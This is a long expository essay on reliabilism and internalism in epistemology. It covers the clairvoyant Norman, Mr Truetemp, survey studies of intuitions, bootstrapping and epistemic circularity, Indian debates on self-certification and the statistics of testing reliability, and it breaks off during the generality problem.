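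Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he has to bet on either this belief or his clairvoyant belief about the President. BonJour says the rational bet is on the belief about the Attorney General. Yet if Norman's clairvoyance never fails, his belief about the President is safer. A friend who had tested Norman's hunches for years would bet on the belief about the President, and BonJour grants that such a friend could use Norman as an instrument, like a thermometer. Norman can't use himself this way because he hasn't seen how accurate his past hunches were.

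### Mr Truetemp

Lehrer published a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that produces thoughts. Mr Truetemp now has frequent and correct thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about it so much, but he accepts the thoughts without checking them. At one point he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer held that he doesn't know this.

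According to *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, Lehrer took the central tenet of externalism to be that the right relation to the world turns a true belief into knowledge "without our having any idea of that relationship". Mr Truetemp's beliefs have this relation to the world, but he is unaware of it.

Lehrer's case avoids a distraction in BonJour's, which is that readers may be unable to take reliable clairvoyance seriously even when the story stipulates it. An accurate thermometer raises no such doubt. The surgeon also designed the device to be accurate, and we can add that he spent months testing it. If Mr Truetemp still doesn't know the temperature, then a knower needs his own reason to trust a process, even one that is accurate, well designed and validated by somebody else.

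### Whether it matters how things look to the believer

BonJour's argument in both cases starts from the idea that a justified belief is one that a person who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods can responsibly hold. He thinks this depends on the believer's own conception of the situation. As far as Norman can tell, nothing connects his belief with the President's movements, so it would be a coincidence if the belief were true. Holding it would therefore be irresponsible, which makes it unjustified. BonJour also thinks that knowledge requires justification, so Norman doesn't know where the President is.

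An externalist will reply that the belief isn't true by coincidence, because Norman has a power that tracks the President's location, whether or not he knows about it. The argument therefore depends on whether the believer's conception of the situation should count for more than the situation itself.

BonJour supports his answer with a comparison to ethics. If an action were justified whenever it had the best consequences, a person who expected and intended to do harm but happened to do good would be justified. BonJour therefore adds the condition that the agent must not believe or intend that the action will have bad consequences. But the equivalent condition for beliefs only rules out people like Samantha, Casper and Maud. Norman is more like someone who acts with no idea of the consequences either way, and it is less obvious what to say about such a person.

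BonJour appeals to responsibility, writing that people have an epistemic duty to reflect critically on their beliefs. Robert Fogelin objected that people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, though most have never heard of the receptors in their muscles and joints that make this possible. If they think there are only five senses, their own opinions imply that they have no such faculty. They haven't reflected critically on it, but nobody would call them irresponsible.

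An internalist could answer that adults have a lifetime of evidence here, since their legs are where they expect whenever they look. But infants and animals lack this evidence. BonJour took this problem seriously, and discussed a German shepherd he once owned, Emma. She certainly seemed to know when a squirrel was across the quad, but he doubted that she even had the idea of a reason. He suggested that common sense may commit people only to saying that Emma knows in some sense, which needn't be the sense that interests internalists.

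### What it costs to agree about Norman

Some reliabilists simply insist that Norman's belief is justified. Most have tried to agree with BonJour about Norman without accepting his general demand.

In 1986 Goldman argued that Norman has a defeater. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign by now, such as hunches that turned out to be right. Since he has noticed nothing, he should conclude that he has no such power. This reply works best for an adult who has had time to check. A four-year-old Norman couldn't follow the reasoning, and if he has no other defeater, Goldman has to say that the child's belief is justified. BonJour also asks why a lack of confirmation should count against clairvoyance but not against eyesight, if people need no evidence that their eyes are reliable. Goldman could say that people have plenty of such evidence, but on his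 theory their visual beliefs were justified before they had any.

Goldman's later, 1992 theory explains why people judge Norman as they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it two-stage or approved-list reliabilism. People first build mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, based on which ones they think have good records in the actual world. When they later judge a particular belief, they look for its process, or a similar one, on these lists. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which many people disapprove of, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even though they know that his power never fails in the story.

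This is plausible psychology, but it doesn't settle whether Norman is justified. A contextualist could turn it into an account on which it is true to call someone justified if the process is on the speaker's list. But then people in a society that had tested its clairvoyants and come to trust them would speak truly if they called Norman justified, and BonJour would speak truly if he denied it. The theory also reintroduces validation, because the approved processes are ones that somebody has observed to work, but it is the people judging Norman who have done the observing, not Norman himself.

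Jack Lyons instead adds a condition about the faculty. He holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". To be primal, a system must have developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and the believer must be unable to introspect any reasoning behind its outputs. Eyesight qualifies. Lyons thinks readers assume that Norman acquired his power recently, perhaps through radioactive waste or a neurosurgical prank, and in that case it doesn't qualify. Mr Truetemp's implant doesn't qualify either.

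On Lyons's theory, an alien whose species develops clairvoyance as humans develop sight could be justified in holding the same belief that Norman holds without justification. Many people will find this acceptable, but the alien may have no more reason than Norman to trust the belief, so BonJour would object to both. Lyons's condition also makes a faculty's history matter, as proper functionalism does. Swampman's eyes didn't develop through learning and innate constraints, so his first beliefs about the swamp would be unjustified.

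Juan Comesaña's evidentialist reliabilism (2010) requires every justified belief to rest on evidence, and the process of forming the belief on that evidence must be reliable. Norman's belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it. But the believer needs no further evidence that the process is reliable, so the view avoids the regress.

The difficulty is saying what counts as evidence. Sally still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it, so she has little to go on except an impression of remembering. If that is evidence, perhaps Norman's feeling of conviction is too. Suppose Norman's belief also came with a vivid image of the President getting out of a car in Manhattan. He could then base his belief on the image, and basing beliefs on such images would be reliable. Comesaña would seemingly have to call him justified, but BonJour would ask what reason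 he has to trust the image.

### What people say about Truetemp

These philosophers mostly take it for granted that Norman and Mr Truetemp lack knowledge or justification. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, tested whether other people agree. They asked undergraduates at Rutgers University about Charles, who is hit by a falling rock that rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature. He doesn't know this happened. Students chose whether he "really knows" that it is 71 degrees in his room or "only believes" it. In another version, well-meaning scientists sent by the elders of the community rewire a man called John. In a third, a radioactive meteor gives the same ability to everyone on an island, including a man called Kal.

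| Story | Western students: "really knows" | East Asian students: "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and the rock | 61 of 189 (32%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| John and the elders | 77 of 217 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Kal and the meteor | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |

Weinberg and his colleagues predicted that East Asian students would be less willing to credit a lone individual with knowledge, and that the gap would close when the community was involved. They called the difference in the first story highly significant, but a two-sided Fisher test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence when one group has only 25 members. The other two comparisons include so few East Asian or Western students that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

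In *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (2008), Swain, Alexander and Weinberg argued that the verdict also depends on what people have just read. They gave undergraduates the story about Charles and asked how far they agreed that he knows the temperature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 when his story came first, 2.4 after a story about a chemist who plainly knows that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas, and 3.2 after one about a man who guesses a coin toss because of a "special feeling". Swain and her colleagues concluded that philosophers shouldn't treat such unstable reactions as evidence. Jennifer Wright reported a similar effect in 2010.

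Later attempts to find this order effect have mostly failed. In *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019), Adrian Ziółkowski describes one experiment in Polish and two in English, in which people were about equally likely to credit Charles with knowledge whichever story came first. Ziółkowski didn't regard this as decisive, and in 2023 another team published three much larger experiments with online participants.

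In the first study, 1,626 people rated Charles on the five-point scale. The average was 3.61 when they read only his story, 3.47 after the chemist and 3.53 after the coin toss, so the order made almost no difference. In the second, 740 people answered yes or no. 39% said that Charles knows when they read only his story, 41% after the chemist and 57% after the coin toss, the same effect that Wright had found. The third used Lehrer's story about the implant, almost word for word, and 555 people answered yes or no. With no other story first, 61% said that the man knows, compared with 65% after a clear case of knowledge and 68% after the coin toss, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

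The order of the stories therefore seems to matter less than Swain and her colleagues thought, and the details of the question may matter more. The average rating for Charles was above the middle of the scale, yet most people who read the same story on its own and had to answer yes or no said that he doesn't know. Most people did say that the man with the implant knows. Approved-list reliabilism may explain the difference, since people trust thermometers and have no reason to trust falling rocks, but the team didn't set out to compare these stories. Either way, Lehrer's example doesn't make it obvious to everyone that reliability falls short of knowledge.

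### Being justified and showing it

William Alston thought the internalist demand often rests on a mistake. In 1980 he accused epistemologists of "level confusion", by which he meant mixing up being justified in a belief with being justified in thinking that one is justified. He also distinguished the state of being justified from the activity of justifying a belief by giving reasons for it. A person can be justified in a belief without ever having given reasons for it.

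Being justified in believing something has to be distinguished from being justified in believing that one is justified, because the first can't always require the second. If it did, the second belief would require a further justified belief that it is justified, and so on without end. Nobody has justified beliefs at every level, so nobody would be justified in believing anything.

BonJour can reply that he asks only for a reason to think that p is true. For a belief like Norman's, though, the reason would have to be roughly that the belief has a certain feature and that beliefs with that feature are usually true, so this one is probably true. One would cite those same premises to show that the belief is justified, and Alston would ask why Norman must already have them to be justified.

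Alston's charge is effective against anyone who argues that Norman's belief is unjustified because he couldn't defend it. But nobody challenges Norman in BonJour's story, and he still seems irrational. Alston's distinction doesn't explain that impression away. Later in the 1980s, Alston himself came to think that a justified belief needs a ground that the believer can become aware of, and Norman has no such ground. Alston didn't require the believer to be able to tell that the ground is a good one.

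### Two compromises

If reliability and reasons are both worth having, perhaps each belongs to a different kind of knowledge. Sosa's distinction between basic, or "animal", knowledge and reflective knowledge can be used in this way. In 2007 he wrote that someone knows p reflectively if and only if they have animal knowledge that they have animal knowledge of p. On this view, BonJour's dog has animal knowledge of the squirrel. Norman has at most animal knowledge of where the President is, and BonJour's complaint is that Norman lacks reflective knowledge.

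Weinberg and his colleagues considered whether their students might have been thinking of animal knowledge, Sosa's less demanding kind. They argued that if so, most students would have said that Charles, John and Kal know the temperature, since all three register it as reliably as a thermostat, but most didn't. The 2023 results for the implant weaken this argument, because 61% of people said that the man knows, and some of them may well have been thinking of animal knowledge.

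Internalists have reason to be dissatisfied with Sosa's formula. Suppose Norman has a second faculty, as mysterious to him as the first, which reliably tells him when his clairvoyance is working. He now has an apt belief about the aptness of his belief, but it seems to him like one hunch on top of another. Sosa has also said that a person's view of their own competence should be part of a coherent picture of themselves and their surroundings. This might exclude the second hunch by requiring something more like a reason, which brings reflective knowledge closer to what BonJour wanted.

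In 1993, Tyler Burge drew a different distinction, between two kinds of "warrant", his general term for the good standing of a belief. Justification, in his narrow sense, consists of reasons that the person has and can reach by thinking. Entitlement is a right to rely on a source such as perception or memory, and a person can have it without understanding it or being able to say what it rests on. Emma can be entitled to believe that there is a squirrel, even though she couldn't give a reason.

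Burge didn't think that every reliable process produces an entitlement. In later work he held that people are entitled to rely on perception because perceptual states get their content from a history of interaction with the surroundings and are reliable in normal conditions. Norman's bare belief doesn't come from a perceptual state, so this account doesn't support it. The account shows how someone can be warranted without having a reason, but it needs a principle to decide which sources people may rely on. Peter Graham's version of entitlement takes that principle from the biological function of a faculty, so it also faces the questions about Swampman.

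### Whether validation belongs to knowing or to claiming to know

When someone says "I know", people naturally ask how, and a person who can't answer will often say "I think so" instead. Reliabilists can accept this, and can agree that Norman shouldn't claim to know where the President is, while still holding that he does know.

BonJour's later position leaves more room for this reply than his early one did. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* notes that when he and Sosa debated the subject in their 2003 book, both set knowledge aside and argued about what reasons people have for thinking their beliefs are true. BonJour writes in an encyclopedia entry, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". An externalist can accept this and still deny that everyone who knows something has a reason to believe it.

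Suppose two nurses have equally accurate thermometers. The first has read her thermometer's calibration certificate, and the second found her thermometer in a drawer. Both thermometers read 39°C, and both readings are correct. If validation is part of warrant and the nurse herself must have the evidence, only the first nurse knows her patient's temperature. If validation is needed only to claim knowledge, both nurses know, but only the first can give a good answer to a doctor who asks how she knows.

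The second nurse shouldn't start a risky treatment on the strength of her reading, and this counts in favour of the stricter view. People usually treat what they know as something they can act on, and she can't responsibly act on this. (She may have some reason to trust the thermometer, because hospital thermometers usually work. To make her like Norman, we have to suppose that she doesn't know this either.) A reliabilist can reply that risky decisions require her to know that she knows, or at least to have good evidence that she does. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that knowledge alone doesn't determine what the nurse may do with it.

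The stricter view has difficulty with the nurses' eyesight, because it requires each nurse to have a reason to trust hers. Both nurses have to read the scale, and the first also had to read the certificate. Neither has a certificate for her eyesight, and she would have to rely on her eyesight to read one.

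## How a process can be validated without assuming that it works

If the nurse asked an optician to test her eyes, the optician would have to look at something during the test and the nurse would have to hear or read the result, so both would be using their senses to find out whether sight is reliable.

Alston (1986) argues in *Epistemic Circularity* that it is very hard to validate a process without assuming that it works. Suppose someone looks out of a kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. Anyone who checks by looking out of the window or at a photograph also relies on perception. Perhaps ecologists could one day calculate where every goldfinch must be, as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it, but they would still need observations to develop and apply their theory. Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who trust their senses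 make successful predictions, and different observers usually agree, but we find this out by looking and listening.

Suppose a researcher checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% are true and concludes that perception is reliable. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular, because she had to rely on perception to get her premises. It isn't logically circular, since the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thought perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly basic, though he didn't claim to have proved it. An argument from reason alone, like Descartes's, might still show that perception is reliable.

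More surprisingly, he thought the researcher's argument could justify its conclusion. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified as long as it rests on experience in the usual way and the person has no strong reason to doubt it. Then the researcher's premises are justified before she has any view about whether perception is reliable, and she can infer the conclusion from them.

Such an argument can't persuade anyone who really distrusts their senses, because they would reject the premises. The researcher also can't defend every belief she has used. If she tries, she soon needs the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. Alston thought this ruled out only an ideal he called "fully reflective justification", which no belief attains, and didn't limit what people can know.

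By 1993 he had seen a further problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes. A fortune teller can also say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. So the argument doesn't help separate good sources from bad ones, and people usually validate a source to find out which kind it is.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel turned this problem into an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge and has no evidence about it either way, although it is in fact reliable. She then does the following:

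1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She takes the gauge's word for it and believes that the tank is full.
3. She deduces that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads, and notes that it has been right every time.
5. She concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Each step seems acceptable under simple reliabilism, because Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge, which she could have tested by putting a dipstick in the tank.

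The trouble starts at the third step. The deduction is valid, but Roxanne compares the gauge's reading with a belief she copied from the gauge. The two would have matched even if the needle had been stuck, so the perfect record she compiles at the fourth step is no evidence that the gauge is reliable.

In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen suggests that reliabilists can reject Roxanne's conclusion because bootstrapping as a whole is unreliable. If she tried it on 100 gauges and only 50 were reliable, she would declare all 100 reliable and be wrong about half. Vogel had objected that one could also describe the process in a way that makes it count as reliable. Briesen replies that this is the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway.

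But if 95 of the 100 gauges are reliable, bootstrapping gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a reliabilist who considers only that figure has to approve of it. A low success rate therefore can't fully explain what is wrong with bootstrapping. As a test for good gauges, it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Like the doctor who declares everyone healthy, Roxanne is usually right if faults are rare, but she cannot identify the faulty gauges.

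### Why not forbid every untested source?

The obvious remedy is to say that Roxanne can't learn anything from the gauge until she knows that it is reliable. In 2002 Stewart Cohen considered the general principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if they know the source is reliable. He argued that theories without such a principle make some knowledge too easy to get. On such a theory, Consuela could see that a vase looks red, conclude that it is red, and deduce that it isn't a white vase under a red lamp, without checking the lighting. Many evidentialists face the same problem as reliabilists, because they also let experience justify a belief before the person has evidence that experience is trustworthy.

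But applying the principle to everything leads to scepticism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, presents the problem as a dilemma about perception. It seems that people can't have justified perceptual beliefs without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable, and that they can't get that justified belief without using perception. If both are true, nobody has any justified perceptual beliefs.

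Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another as parts of a system, so they can say that a person gains knowledge of the world and knowledge of her own reliability together. James Van Cleve objected that this makes knowledge no harder to get. Roxanne could go through the same steps, and a coherentist would say only that she comes to know about the tank and the gauge at the same moment. To stop her, the principle has to require that she first know the gauge is reliable. But a person whose only sources were sight, touch and memory would then have to test sight by touch, touch by memory and memory by sight, so she could never begin. Adding more sources would only make the circle longer. Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping altogether will lead to scepticism.

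As a solution, Crispin Wright proposed that people are entitled to accept that perception is reliable without any evidence for it, but still need evidence that things like fuel gauges are reliable. This matches ordinary practice, but it isn't obvious why it is right, since nobody's being able to test perception from outside is no evidence that perception works.

### Investigations that can't go against the hypothesis

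If some untested sources are allowed, Roxanne's mistake must have another explanation. Titelbaum suggests one in *Tell Me You Love Me*, with a story about a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly made up if it is false. The king knows Giacomo will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death. The rumour is in fact true, so Giacomo tells true stories all evening, but it would be absurd for the king to conclude from them that Giacomo is a ladies' man.

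Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. Let p be the hypothesis, J "the person has justification for" and K "the person knows", with 1 marking a time before the investigation and 2 a time after it. The investigation is no-lose if:

- ¬J₁(p): the person has no justification for p beforehand.
- K₁(¬J₂(¬p)): they know beforehand that they won't end up with justification for thinking p false.
- K₁(p → J₂(p)): they know beforehand that if p is true, they will end up with justification for p.

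Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, except in a few odd cases, such as those involving memory loss. If simple reliabilism is true and Roxanne knows it, her procedure is such an investigation. The diagnosis also covers a version without induction, in which Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, and so needs only one reading to "deduce" that it is always right.

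Titelbaum traces the idea behind this, that a test must be able to fail, back through Karl Popper to Francis Bacon. But it creates a problem for reliabilists. If Roxanne could notice at the end that her readings had given her no justification, this would be evidence that the gauge was bad, so her investigation could have counted against the gauge after all. Externalists deny that people can always notice this. Titelbaum therefore thinks that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must either give up externalism or deny that people always have justification for what follows from their justified beliefs.

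A test of a process can be worthless even if the process could have failed it. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* describes a fortune teller, Al, who asks his crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable and gets the answer yes. The answer could have been no, so his investigation wasn't "no-lose" (guaranteed to support the hypothesis). But the result of a good test must also depend on whether the hypothesis is true, and there is no reason to think that Al's does. Testing perception against itself is better than this because the senses can reveal one another's mistakes. For example, a straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight.

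### Weisberg's ban on feedback

Jonathan Weisberg argued that the fault lies in Roxanne's induction. To see why, suppose a bird-watcher has seen 100 ravens, all black. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the next raven has a probability of 101/102, or 99.0%, of being black. The bird-watcher concludes that it will be black, counts it as a 101st black raven, and repeats this for each raven after that. Once her count reaches 1,000, the probability has risen to 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, even though she has seen only 100 ravens.

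Weisberg's No Feedback rule forbids this. Suppose someone infers intermediate conclusions from their evidence, then uses those to infer a final conclusion that has to reach a certain probability to be justified. The argument fails if the evidence alone doesn't make the final conclusion that probable. Roxanne's evidence is a list of gauge readings, such as "full", "a quarter" and "half", and her intermediate conclusions are the levels in the tank. The readings alone don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable, so she can't use the levels to reach that conclusion. If she measures the levels with a dipstick, she no longer infers them from the gauge, and the rule doesn't forbid her argument.

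The rule also blocks the reasoning of Charlie, who already knows that his gauge is reliable and uses Roxanne's method to conclude that it is extremely reliable. Cohen's principle wouldn't block it, since he meets its requirement.

One complaint about No Feedback is that it still lets Roxanne know how much petrol she has from a gauge she has never checked. Another problem is that Weisberg intended it as a limit on induction, so it doesn't clearly apply when she knows that the gauge is always right or always wrong. If he extended it to that case, she would know that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but she couldn't use this to conclude that the gauge is always right, even though that follows from what she knows. This is one of the drawbacks Titelbaum described.

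Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg's ban is too broad and that modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science. In 1980, Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often use a hypothesis when testing it. Scientists might assume a gas law to calculate a constant from one set of measurements, then check whether a second set gives the same constant. Glymour thought this was legitimate as long as other data would have counted against the hypothesis. Roxanne's test fails this condition because no reading of her gauge could have counted against its reliability.

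### When methods agree

The dipstick helps because it is a different method. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that has also passed enough tests against the person's other methods. The person needn't remember the tests or have meant to carry them out. Most drivers have tested their fuel gauges by filling the tank and seeing how much goes in.

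This proposal is an unusual compromise between Goldman and BonJour, because it requires validation but doesn't require the believer to have the evidence in mind. The methods are still used to validate one another, so the validation is still circular, though the circle is wider. The proposal also seems to imply that a baby's first look at the world justifies no beliefs, since the baby hasn't yet tested its eyesight against anything. Proper functionalists and Goldman would both disagree.

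Agreement between two methods can be strong evidence that their answer is right, even when neither method is very good. Suppose two methods each give the right answer to 80% of questions that have ten possible answers, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Both will be right 64% of the time, but they will agree on a wrong answer only about 0.4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 99.3% of the time. This depends entirely on the independence of their mistakes. Two fuel gauges connected to the same faulty float, for example, will agree even when both are wrong.

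### Mimamsa and Nyaya

Indian philosophers argued for centuries about whether a cognition, such as seeing water in the distance, is certified by itself or by something else.

The Mimamsa school, which interpreted the Vedas, held that a cognition certifies itself. In the seventh century Kumarila Bhatta argued that people should accept a cognition unless another cognition contradicts it or they find a fault in its source. His main argument was that requiring certification leads to a regress. If seeing water needs a second cognition to certify it, then the second needs a third, and so on without end. And if a later cognition can do without certification, he argued, so can the first. Alston used almost the same argument against BonJour.

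The Mimamsa philosophers also had a religious reason for their view. They believed that the Vedas have no author who could have lied or made a mistake, and that nobody can check the Vedas' teachings about ritual duty by observation. Kumarila's principle therefore implies that people should accept these teachings. This illustrates a weakness of accepting sources by default, because a source that nobody can test would remain accepted even if it were wrong.

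Philosophers of the Nyaya school, which specialized in logic and the theory of knowledge, held that a further check, such as successful action, certifies a belief as knowledge. A thirsty traveller sees what could be either water or a mirage. He walks over and drinks, his thirst goes away, and he infers that he saw correctly. He didn't have to be certain before he set out, since people often act on beliefs they aren't sure of. For Nyaya, he may already have known that there was water when he first saw it, but he learns that he knew only after drinking it.

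Mimamsa's regress threatens this account too, because the traveller's awareness that his thirst has gone is another cognition. Nyaya philosophers answered that a cognition needs certification only when there is a reason to doubt it, and the traveller, who has just had a long drink, doesn't doubt that his thirst has gone. They also compared sources of knowledge to a merchant's balance, which is used to weigh gold but can itself be tested with a piece of gold of known weight. A source of knowledge can likewise serve as an instrument on one occasion and be tested on another, so we don't need to test them all at once.

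This is a good answer to the regress, but it requires accepting that some cognitions can go without certification, at least until someone doubts them. Gangesa, a fourteenth-century Nyaya philosopher, still argued that cognitions do not certify themselves. If they did, he said, people would never doubt what they had just seen, yet they often do in unfamiliar surroundings.

Success can also be a coincidence. The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who walks towards a mirage and happens to find water there, hidden under a rock. One success is therefore weak evidence that he can tell water from a mirage. He would need to succeed many times in different places to show it.

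### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a type of thermometer is right at least 99% of the time. It compares readings with a laboratory standard and counts a reading as right if it is within half a degree. If the thermometer fails in a proportion ε of cases, and the trials are independent, the probability that it passes n trials without a single failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The hospital wants this to be no more than some small number δ when ε is 1%:

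(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.9957 / 0.01005, or about 298.1, so the hospital needs 299 trials without a failure. For 90% reliability it would need 29, and for 99.9% it would need 2,995.

Statisticians say that such a result shows 99% reliability "at 95% confidence". This means that a thermometer that falls short of the standard would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the thermometer meets the standard. If the hospital tested 1,000 types that all fail slightly more than 1% of the time, nearly 50 would pass despite being below standard.

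The hospital also has to decide on the test in advance. If it restarts the test after every failure, even a mediocre thermometer will eventually give 299 correct readings in a row. The hospital could decide at the start to allow one failure, but then it would need 473 trials.

Often people want to know how reliable a process is, and not just whether it meets a standard. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound that helps with this. If p is the true reliability and p̂ is the proportion of correct results in n independent trials, then:

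P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). For an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, t is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.689 / 0.0008, or about 4,600. This is conservative, since the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 2,400 even in the worst case, but Hoeffding's bound involves no approximation and holds whatever the true reliability is.

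The hospital needs more trials if it uses the same test to choose among many candidates. Imagine 1,000 people who each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will usually get 65 or more right, though none is better than a coin. To allow for this, the hospital can add up the probabilities of a misleading result for each candidate, which multiplies Hoeffding's bound by 1,000. The number of trials becomes ln(2,000/δ) / (2t²), or about 13,200. Testing 1,000 times as many candidates takes less than three times as many trials because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Alternatively, the hospital could use one test to pick a winner and then test that winner on about 4,600 fresh trials.

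All these figures assume that the trials are independent random draws from the cases in which people will use the process. The ornamental thermometer that was right in melting ice and boiling water would pass 299 trials in melting ice, but nobody could learn from them how it performs at body temperature. The formulas also assume that someone can tell which results are correct. If Roxanne checked her gauge against itself 13,200 times, none of those checks would count as a trial, because none could show whether the gauge was correct.

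### Harman and Kulkarni on induction

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni applied this kind of mathematics to induction in their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*. They used statistical learning theory to study which methods of learning from examples are reliable and how many examples those methods need. The theory's central results come from work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the 1960s.

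Take Ramsey's toadstools. A forager has a collection of toadstools and knows which are poisonous. She considers every rule of the form "a toadstool is poisonous if its cap is at least so many centimetres wide" and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes about her collection. The calculation for 1,000 candidates doesn't apply here, because the width could be any number, so there are infinitely many rules.

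Vapnik and Chervonenkis saw that the important quantity is the number of different ways the rules can sort the examples. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten toadstools into poisonous and harmless. If their caps all have different widths, the forager's rules can produce only 11 of these, so she has far fewer distinct candidates than it seems. The VC dimension of a set of rules, named after the two mathematicians, is the largest number of examples that the rules can sort in every possible way. The forager's rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can classify a single toadstool either way, but they can't classify the narrower of two toadstools as poisonous and the wider as harmless.

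If the VC dimension is finite, then with enough examples the rule she picks will very probably do almost as well on new toadstools as the best rule in the set. This holds however widths and poisons are distributed in nature. There is no such guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. The king's investigation had a similar defect, because fitting the examples at hand is not a test for a set of rules that can fit any examples. Harman and Kulkarni point out that even a set of rules that looks simple can have this defect. Sine waves with a single adjustable number have an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit almost anything.

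The theory doesn't prove that the forager will find a good rule. If whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on the colour of its gills, the best rule about cap width may be hardly better than guessing. Some more flexible methods approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, whatever the distribution, but no fixed number of examples is enough to get close to it for every distribution.

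The theory also doesn't prove that new toadstools will be like the old ones. Like the formulas for the thermometer, it assumes that the examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. David Hume's problem of induction was that every argument people have for such an assumption already relies on experience, and Harman and Kulkarni don't claim to supply one that doesn't. The forager can test her rule on a few hundred toadstools from a new wood. If she picks them at random, she will have good evidence about that wood this autumn, but she will have to assume that next autumn's toadstools will be similar.

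## Which process is judged, and over which cases

The forager knew which rule she was testing and which wood her toadstools came from. People rarely specify a process or a range of cases when they form a belief. If reliability decides whether they are justified, something has to settle which process they used and which uses of it count towards its success rate. The question of which process they used is the generality problem, which arose earlier over the doctor's test and Sam's brain lesion. Both reliabilists and their critics regard it as one of the main difficulties for the view.

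### Smith's maple tree

Conee and Feldman give the standard example in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Smith has good eyesight and can recognize common trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her belief is clearly justified, but the process that produced it belongs to endlessly many types, which differ in reliability.

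| Process type | Reliability | Verdict on Smith's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a belief by sight | Fairly reliable | Probably justified |
| Believing that a maple is nearby because of a distinctively maple-like look | Very reliable | Justified |
| Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction | Unreliable, since few solid obstructions are windows | Unjustified |
| Forming this very belief at this very moment | Right in its only case | Justified, like every other true belief |

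A type can be too narrow, as in the last row, where the process is reliable just when the belief is true. It can also be too broad. A quick glance at the garden justifies Smith in believing that there is a tree in it, but not in believing that the tree has exactly 4,312 leaves. But if the type is "a quick glance", both beliefs come from the same process and so must be equally justified.

Until reliabilists say which type matters, Conee and Feldman argue, their theory implies nothing about Smith. They set three requirements for an answer:

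- It must be principled. Someone who says that the "suitable" horse wins every race, and works out which features are suitable by looking at the winners, has explained nothing.
- It must give sensible verdicts. A rule that assigned every process to some type or other would be easy to invent, but most such rules would make Smith unjustified or wishful thinkers justified.
- It must stay true to reliabilism. One could recognize only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", and get plausible results. But the quality of the evidence would then be doing all the work.

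They don't ask for precision where justification itself is vague. Even so, they thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

### Types taken from psychology

If a belief comes from a process in someone's head, psychologists might be able to find out which one. William Alston proposed in 1995 that each belief results from one psychologically real function, which takes certain features of experience as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. For example, whether Smith responded to the shape of the leaves and not to the bark is a matter of fact.

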